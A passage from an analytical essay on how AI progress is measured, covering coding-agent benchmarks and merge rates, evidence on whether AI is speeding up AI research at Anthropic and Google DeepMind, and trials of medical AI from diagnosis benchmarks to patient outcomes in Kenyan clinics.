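| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extended | 53.8% | 57.6% | 93% |

Solutions that clear the blockers usually meet most of the other criteria too, so the two measures give similar values and rank these models in the same order. In other cases the rankings could differ. For example, if one agent passes 50% of tasks and averages 80% on those, and another passes 45% and averages 96% on those, the second has the higher rubric score (43% against 40%), even though maintainers would merge more of the first agent's work.

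Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on the benchmark's first revision, describes the benchmark as a test of whether agents can produce mergeable fixes. The page's chart shows only the rubric score, and the page explains that it leaves out the pass rate. A reader who mistook the rubric score for the share of mergeable patches would slightly underestimate that share, by 2.5 points for Fable 5 on the Main tasks.

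### Results for the newest models

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the program, the agent should find and fix it in both places.

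| Model | Rubric score, FrontierCode 2.0 | Rubric score, FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

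The best and worst of these models are 11 points apart on the old version and 28 points apart on the new one. Cognition made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter at the same time, so the scores do not show which change was harder for the weaker models.

The highest published result is 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 32.4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Anthropic's table doesn't specify which of the two measures it uses, but its figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra match Cognition's rubric scores. If the 49.1% is also a rubric score, Fable 5.2 cleared every blocker on at least 49.1% of its attempts. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK, which gives neither model's score.

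These results are much lower than the same companies' scores on older benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, while Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. But the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so these scores do not show what share of code that passes tests would be merged. The METR study does, because it applied both kinds of grading to the same patches.

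Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-bench takes a similar approach to Cognition's. It reports a "tasteful solve rate" for work that is both correct and well designed. The four leading models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all score 34.7%.

### Merged fixes that do not speed anything up

Maintainers also make mistakes. For 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle errors in the merged code. In one case, an automated audit found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project.

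Claims about speed are a good test of how much a merge shows, because they can be measured afterwards. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 performance problems that six coding agents had tried to fix in 582 public projects. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes on which they had reached a decision. The researchers then ran 30 of the merged fixes themselves:

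- 18 met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement.
- 3 made the software faster, but by less than the pull request claimed.
- 9 produced no significant gain or made it slower.

Of the 30 fixes, 14 changed how the software behaves on inputs that its tests do not cover. These 14 overlap with the groups above, so between 4 and 16 fixes met the criterion and left this behaviour unchanged. Some of the changes may be harmless.

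The 60% success rate comes from only 30 fixes, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 42% to 75%. The sample also contained only fixes that changed a test, which may not be typical. Qi and colleagues also ran 23 rejected fixes and confirmed the claimed speed-up in 6 of them. This does not prove that maintainers can identify the good fixes, because the rejected fixes were selected differently and tested in a simpler trial of three runs, mostly on workloads the agents had built.

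Other results suggest that maintainers rarely have the evidence to judge the fixes. Only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark, and fixes with tests of any kind were no more likely to be merged. Acceptance did rise with the agent's track record in the project, from 31–37% to 70%.

A fix that Devin submitted to the scheduling software Cal.com shows how this can happen. According to the pull request, the fix cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds, an 85-fold improvement. It included a test that failed if the calculation took more than two seconds. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, another approved the fix, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. The test would catch a return to six seconds, but it would also pass a fix with a far smaller speed-up. Run times are also hard to measure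 reliably. Earlier research that Qi and colleagues cite found that even a detail as minor as the order in which a program's parts are linked can turn an apparent speed-up into a slowdown.

A merge rate can also reflect work that other people did on an agent's code. Qi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Watanabe and others, in which maintainers merged most pull requests from Claude Code, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. METR's agents did not get this kind of help. Because of such revisions, the merge rate is a reasonable measure of what people and agents achieve together, but a poor measure of what the agent can do alone.

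### Whether agents' code lasts

Another way to judge merged code is to measure how long it goes unchanged. Studies of this have had conflicting results. One found that human code survived longer than code from every agent it examined, another found no significant difference, and a third found that some agents' code needed fewer changes than human code.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab investigated how much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure survival. They studied 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. They analysed these lines in 88 ways by varying nine choices, including how to follow a line when it moves to another file, whether a change of spacing counts as a modification, and whether to compare agents with people in the same project or across all projects.

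The measured survival rate of an agent's code also depends on whether each line or each pull request is given equal weight. Suppose an agent makes three pull requests, of 10, 10 and 980 lines, and developers later rewrite all of the largest one and leave the others alone. Only 2% of the agent's lines survive, but the average survival rate across the pull requests is 67%. In an earlier study of the same data, Rahman and colleagues found that agents' lines lasted longer than human lines in the same project when each pull request had equal weight, but not when each line did.

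Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choices made in the analysis affected the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works more autonomously, the conclusion depended on these choices. When the researchers compared Devin's code with human code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner. When they allowed for similarities between lines in the same project, only 3 of the 22 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within projects showed no difference.

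Independence matters so much here because one commit can change hundreds of lines at once. If each of n projects contributes m lines, and the outcomes of two lines in the same project have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent lines by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The projects in this study contributed an average of about 3,970 lines each. Even a correlation of 0.01 between lines from the same project would multiply the variance by about 41 and the standard error by more than six, enough to make many apparently clear differences indistinguishable from noise.

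Survival is also hard to interpret. Developers may leave a line alone because it works well or because nobody uses that part of the program, and they may change a good line to add a feature. Researchers therefore try to classify the reason for each change, often by searching the developer's description of it for keywords. Rahman and colleagues found that three language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and that keyword rules agreed with them much less. Developers appeared to modify Devin's code for different reasons than human code only when the researchers classified the changes by keyword.

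## AI-written code and the pace of AI research

Companies that develop AI systems now use them to write most of the code for the next ones. The final outcome is how fast AI systems improve. The intermediate outcomes are the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code each engineer produces and the share of research work that AI leads.

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. But METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as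 before.

### Why safety policies depend on the pace

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies commonly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger precautions. Some thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research.

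The pace matters because safeguards take time to build and test. If a company needs six months to test a safeguard and its models improve twice as fast as before, the models will gain what used to be a year's worth of progress during the test. Anthropic warned in its filing that models could develop faster than it can put suitable safety and security measures in place, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

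The share of code written by AI can't show whether AI is speeding up AI research. That share could reach 100% without any change in pace if AI only wrote what engineers would have written anyway and other work limited the pace. Research could also speed up a great deal while people still did much of the work. METR raised this point in May 2026, when it criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Google DeepMind sets separate levels for acceleration and automation, as its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains.

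### What the code and research shares measure

The share of code written by AI is hard to interpret even as a measure of output. If engineers keep writing as much code by hand as before, an AI share of 75% means total output has quadrupled, and a share of 90% means it has grown tenfold. If engineers write less by hand, the same shares could mean no growth. Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later called the number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

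Anthropic's two code figures are also hard to reconcile. If output per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and AI writes exactly 90% of it, each engineer writes 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024, which seems unlikely. Either the AI share is well above 90% (about 98% would leave the handwritten amount unchanged) or the two figures measure different things.

The research share is more relevant to the pace of research, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it. Even if the 26% is accurate, readers can infer little about speed from it. Suppose that people would otherwise have done all the work that Claude led, and that supervising Claude took no time. The same staff could then do 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times as much work. The gain would be smaller if Claude led mainly projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

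### What lies between code and progress

Somebody has to review code before a company can rely on it, and even code that passes its tests is often not good enough to merge. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, wait for computing power to run them and work out what the results mean. Faster coding shortens only part of this process. If coding takes a fraction f of the time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

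1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes up half the time in a research process, making the coding ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

This formula assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code. Under that assumption, a team that initially spent half its time coding could never produce more than twice as much code, because its other work would still take as long. But Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If the number is right, researchers must be using more code per project, for example by running an extra experiment instead of thinking for longer.

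In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate what the eightfold increase implies. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and let σ describe how easily researchers can substitute code for other work. In the simplest version, researchers start by spending half their time on coding and then divide their time in the best way. Relative to the level before AI,

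code output = 2g^σ / (1 + g^(σ − 1))

research output = ((1 + g^(σ − 1)) / 2)^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ = 1, the second formula becomes the square root of g. The table shows the conditions needed for code output to rise eightfold.

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Coding speed-up required | Resulting research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 272 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
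| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

The required coding speed-up varies greatly, but research output stays between 2.5 and 2.9 times its old level. Kwa could therefore argue, without knowing how much faster researchers coded, that they had probably become more than twice as productive.

The argument assumes that the extra code is useful. If half of it is padding, the amount of useful code has risen only fourfold, and with σ = 1, research output doubles. A commenter on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa presented the conclusion as a personal view, and others at METR disagreed with it.

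Making researchers more productive also speeds up progress less than proportionally, because progress depends on computing power too. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of research output and computing power. If computing power stays on its earlier trend, multiplying research output by 2.8 multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.7. The true exponents are unknown, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

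People also still made many of the decisions that determine whether an experiment is worth running. According to the website The State of AI, Anthropic said in mid-2026 that choosing goals was a substantial weakness of Claude.

### Why developers' own estimates are unreliable

Skipping these intermediate steps and asking staff how much faster they work calls for caution. The best-known reason is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

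Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. With AI, they took 19% longer. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because the trial tested tools from early 2025. METR ran a second trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. These estimates of the time saved are probably too low, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI.

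METR concluded that the design could no longer measure the effect reliably. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had come to depend on AI so heavily that they would not work in the control group. Their way of working had also changed, which made the time spent on a task harder to measure. METR has since looked for other methods. METR's *Notes* describe how Amy Deng tried to use 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set an upper limit on productivity gains.

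Even an accurate estimate of speed may not show how much more people achieve. METR therefore asked about the value of work as well as its speed when it surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten, which is a tenfold gain in speed. But if the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the dashboard, and considers it worth two hours of ordinary work, the value produced in that hour has only doubled.

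### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. It gave METR access to such evidence from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

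The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year after October 2025 / growth per year before October 2025

METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The acceleration would be 1.9 if, for example, the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. After considering the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought the true figure was probably about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

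Including unreleased models changed the estimate of acceleration. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). From the released models alone, an observer could have argued that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI).

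The estimates below all concern Anthropic, though they cover different periods and use different baselines.

| Evidence | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026, against 2024 | Over 45 times |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Code merged per contributor, second quarter of 2026, against before AI | 8 times |
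| Median estimate of own output with Claude Mythos Preview, poll of 130 research staff | About 4 times |
| Growth of the capability index, against before October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement of the pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times |

The 12-fold figure reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* comes from informal polls and interviews. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The measures of code and personal productivity are all at least twice the measured change in pace.

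METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If that means 80% of the additional speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The attribution is less well supported than the estimate of the acceleration itself, because no comparison company did the same research without AI.

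The index is also an imperfect measure of the final outcome. Its tasks have easily checked answers, so it may overstate progress on less clearly defined work. Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. But METR noted that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates had risen again recently.

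Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent readers from recalculating the reported confidence interval. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly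 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's remarks

A month earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, had found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole. AI nevertheless wrote more than 75% of the company's production code.

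*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, says that the share of code changes that engineers delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% to 11.9% between April and September. About 88% still needed human work. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. Google's report drew partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

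Google DeepMind measured the pace with an internal index based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. The second rate is about 30% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six months of scores are too few to distinguish a modest acceleration from noise, so the pace may still have increased. A 1.3-fold acceleration would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic.

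Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. That explanation may be correct, but testing it would require estimating what the same resources would have achieved without help from AI.

At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent gains in the company's models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). The company had released several more Gemini 4 models by then, so the situation may have changed since the report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect, as *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) points out, so the interview cannot replace a measurement, though it is a reason to repeat the earlier one with the newer models.

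### A threshold met on expected acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met if the company observes or expects a sharp acceleration in progress driven by AI. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. According to UA.News's more cautious account of an updated filing, Anthropic said that it may soon reach the threshold, had not identified any current model as exceeding it and was still evaluating the data.

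Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the policy and METR's findings as showing that the observed acceleration had already put Anthropic over the threshold. Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, which said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code but that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed that report and concluded that it understated the acceleration at the time.

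The argument for acting on expectations is that the final outcome takes too long to measure. Anthropic's index began to rise faster around October 2025, but the outside estimate of a doubling did not come out until 13 months later. The company has acknowledged that it was sometimes slow to notice past accelerations and may miss future ones. Google DeepMind's index illustrates the statistical problem. When an analyst fits a straight line to evenly spaced scores, doubling the length of the period makes the estimated slope about 2.8 times as precise. Waiting another six months would therefore make the estimate much more precise, but if the pace had doubled, the models would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in a year.

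METR also found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. This finding only weakly supports an early warning, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and METR had little confidence in its conclusion.

Expectations can be too low or too high. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who extrapolated from the staff polls or the volume of code would have predicted a far larger acceleration than METR found. A rule based on expectations also gives the company more discretion to take precautions early or put them off, since outsiders can check a forecast only after the period it covers.

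The argument that waiting is too late is convincing for precautions that a company can later relax, such as tighter security or an outside review before it trains the next model. A false alarm would waste some time and money, while a missed acceleration could leave dangerous abilities without safeguards. The argument is a much weaker reason to report the share of code written by AI instead of the pace of research. Accelerated drug approval is a useful model because it allows action on a surrogate outcome but requires a later trial. Similarly, a company that declares a threshold met because it expects acceleration could state how fast it expects its capability index to rise, then publish the actual rate six months later.

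## Correct diagnoses and patients' health in medical AI

An AI model's medical knowledge improves a patient's health only if the model finds the right diagnosis, the person using it reaches that diagnosis too, a clinician acts on it, and the patient does better than they would have without the model. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but with different systems and users, so we can't multiply the results together.

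### Whether the model finds the diagnosis

Microsoft published a test of the first link in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a language model plays several members of a medical team discussing a case. The system starts with the patient's initial complaint, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's original design, in which a second language model holds the case record and reveals only what the system asks for.

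The results below come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians were generalists who worked alone and could consult reference materials. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, hospitals usually give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, and the study included neither. The first row therefore doesn't show how much better a hospital would do with the system.

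The lead of Microsoft's system over physicians also depends on what the physicians were allowed to use. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of physicians working without textbooks or colleagues. In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO scored about the same, but the physicians did better, so its score was only 2.3 times theirs.

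Much of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases, and adding Microsoft's system raised this by only about four percentage points. The system did cut the estimated cost per case, which was $8,400 with GPT-5 alone, by about $3,000. In the emergency cases, it did not significantly improve accuracy or cost. It helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

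The emergency cases were closer to ordinary practice, but they were still selected. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that they came from admitted hospital patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records contain similar errors, some correct answers may have counted as wrong. When a record lacked a test result, the simulation could generate one that nobody had observed in the patient.

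Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real emergency department records and found that an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, who was not involved in the study, cautioned that reaching a tricky final diagnosis does not necessarily reflect what happens in real care (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026).

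### Whether people using a model find it

In the MAI-DxO benchmark, the system gets its information about the patient from a written case record. Real patients may leave out an important symptom or misunderstand the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested whether members of the public could get the right answer from a model capable of giving it.

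Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study collected 600 responses in each group.

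| Share of responses with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred because participants and models did not exchange enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later.

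The second drop is larger. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but only about half as many final answers included one. One reason is that the models also suggested wrong conditions. They offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

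Participants without an AI model were better at naming a relevant condition than those with one. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which implies that roughly 47% of them succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models scored over 80% on some sets of medical exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of participants got the corresponding scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did best on different scenarios than people did.

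The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were imagining an illness, so they had less reason to read the answers carefully than someone in pain would. The study is therefore a poor guide to how well people do with current models, but it is a good reason to test those models with people as well.

### Whether clinicians act on the advice

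Clinicians know which symptoms matter, so they may use a model better than the public does. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but may ignore the advice.

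Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the AI tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without access. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

The table shows results from the main study period. The two columns of error rates are calculated from the study's figures for relative reductions and for the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

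| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

Installing the tool was not enough to produce these reductions. During the first month, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the share was almost as high among clinicians with AI Consult as among those who could not see its alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and told them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among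 the others.

The physicians rated written notes, which is a weakness of the study because AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write more. By the end, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. Some of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping, especially for history-taking, where errors fell most. The raters also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because the advice also came from a language model.

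### Whether patients got better

Penda called patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234), and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The study's abstract reports the reductions in errors and the clinicians' favourable opinions of the tool but omits this result, which appears in the introduction. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

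*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial whose primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who did not know which group a patient was in made the follow-up calls, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event.

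| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI in the raw counts, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Neither result shows a clear effect. The results can differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, the analysis included 329 patients from the AI group and 24 from the control group, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If failures are more common at clinics where more of the patients were in the AI group, the raw rate will make AI look worse even if it helps at every clinic. The adjusted estimate is better, but the apparent benefit depends on the adjustment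 being right.

The trial's intermediate measures looked better with AI when experts judged the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high with AI for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear difference in several actions, including correct use of antibiotics and starting treatment for high blood pressure, though few patients were eligible for some of these comparisons.

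Clinicians often did not follow good advice in full. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% completely, 57% partly and 23% not at all.

The trial report leads with the primary outcome. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, puts the secondary outcome in its title and the result for patients in the line below. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who sees only the title doesn't learn whether patients did better.

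Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She credits the AI tool with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and prescribed medication. Without the referral, the infant might still have seemed well two weeks later.

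### Why fewer errors may not show up in patients' health

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not their treatment was ideal. In the 2025 study, the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered the call were not feeling better. If those patients were typical, the patient felt better after at least 92% of the visits with a treatment error. The errors may still cause harm that a call after eight days would miss. An unnecessary antibiotic contributes to drug resistance, and untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later.

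Bad outcomes are therefore rare, and a trial needs many patients to detect a change in them. Let p₁ be the failure rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of patients needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Agweyu and colleagues expected treatment to fail in 2% of patients without AI and designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%. The sample-size formula gives 2,300 patients per group. They then allowed for losing 10% of patients and multiplied the sample by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. This brought the total to about 7,700, and they set a target of 9,000.

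The table repeats the calculation for smaller effects.

| Reduction in treatment failure | Failure rate with AI | Patients per group, before allowances | Total patients, with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 20% | 1.60% | 17,300 | 58,000 |
| 13% | 1.74% | 42,600 | 142,000 |
| 6.5% | 1.87% | 176,000 | 588,000 |

If treatment failures fell by the same proportion as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, we would expect a 13% reduction. If errors cause only half of the failures, the expected reduction is 6.5%, and the trial would need more patients than Penda sees in a year to detect it. Detecting the fall in treatment errors takes only about 750 rated visits per group, before any allowances.

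The larger totals are optimistic, because the factor of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician. If the same 100 clinicians each saw 1,400 patients, the factor would be about nine. A larger trial therefore needs more clinicians as well as more time. Researchers could also study sicker patients. If 20% of patients had bad outcomes without AI, detecting a 13% reduction would take about 3,500 patients per group instead of 42,600.

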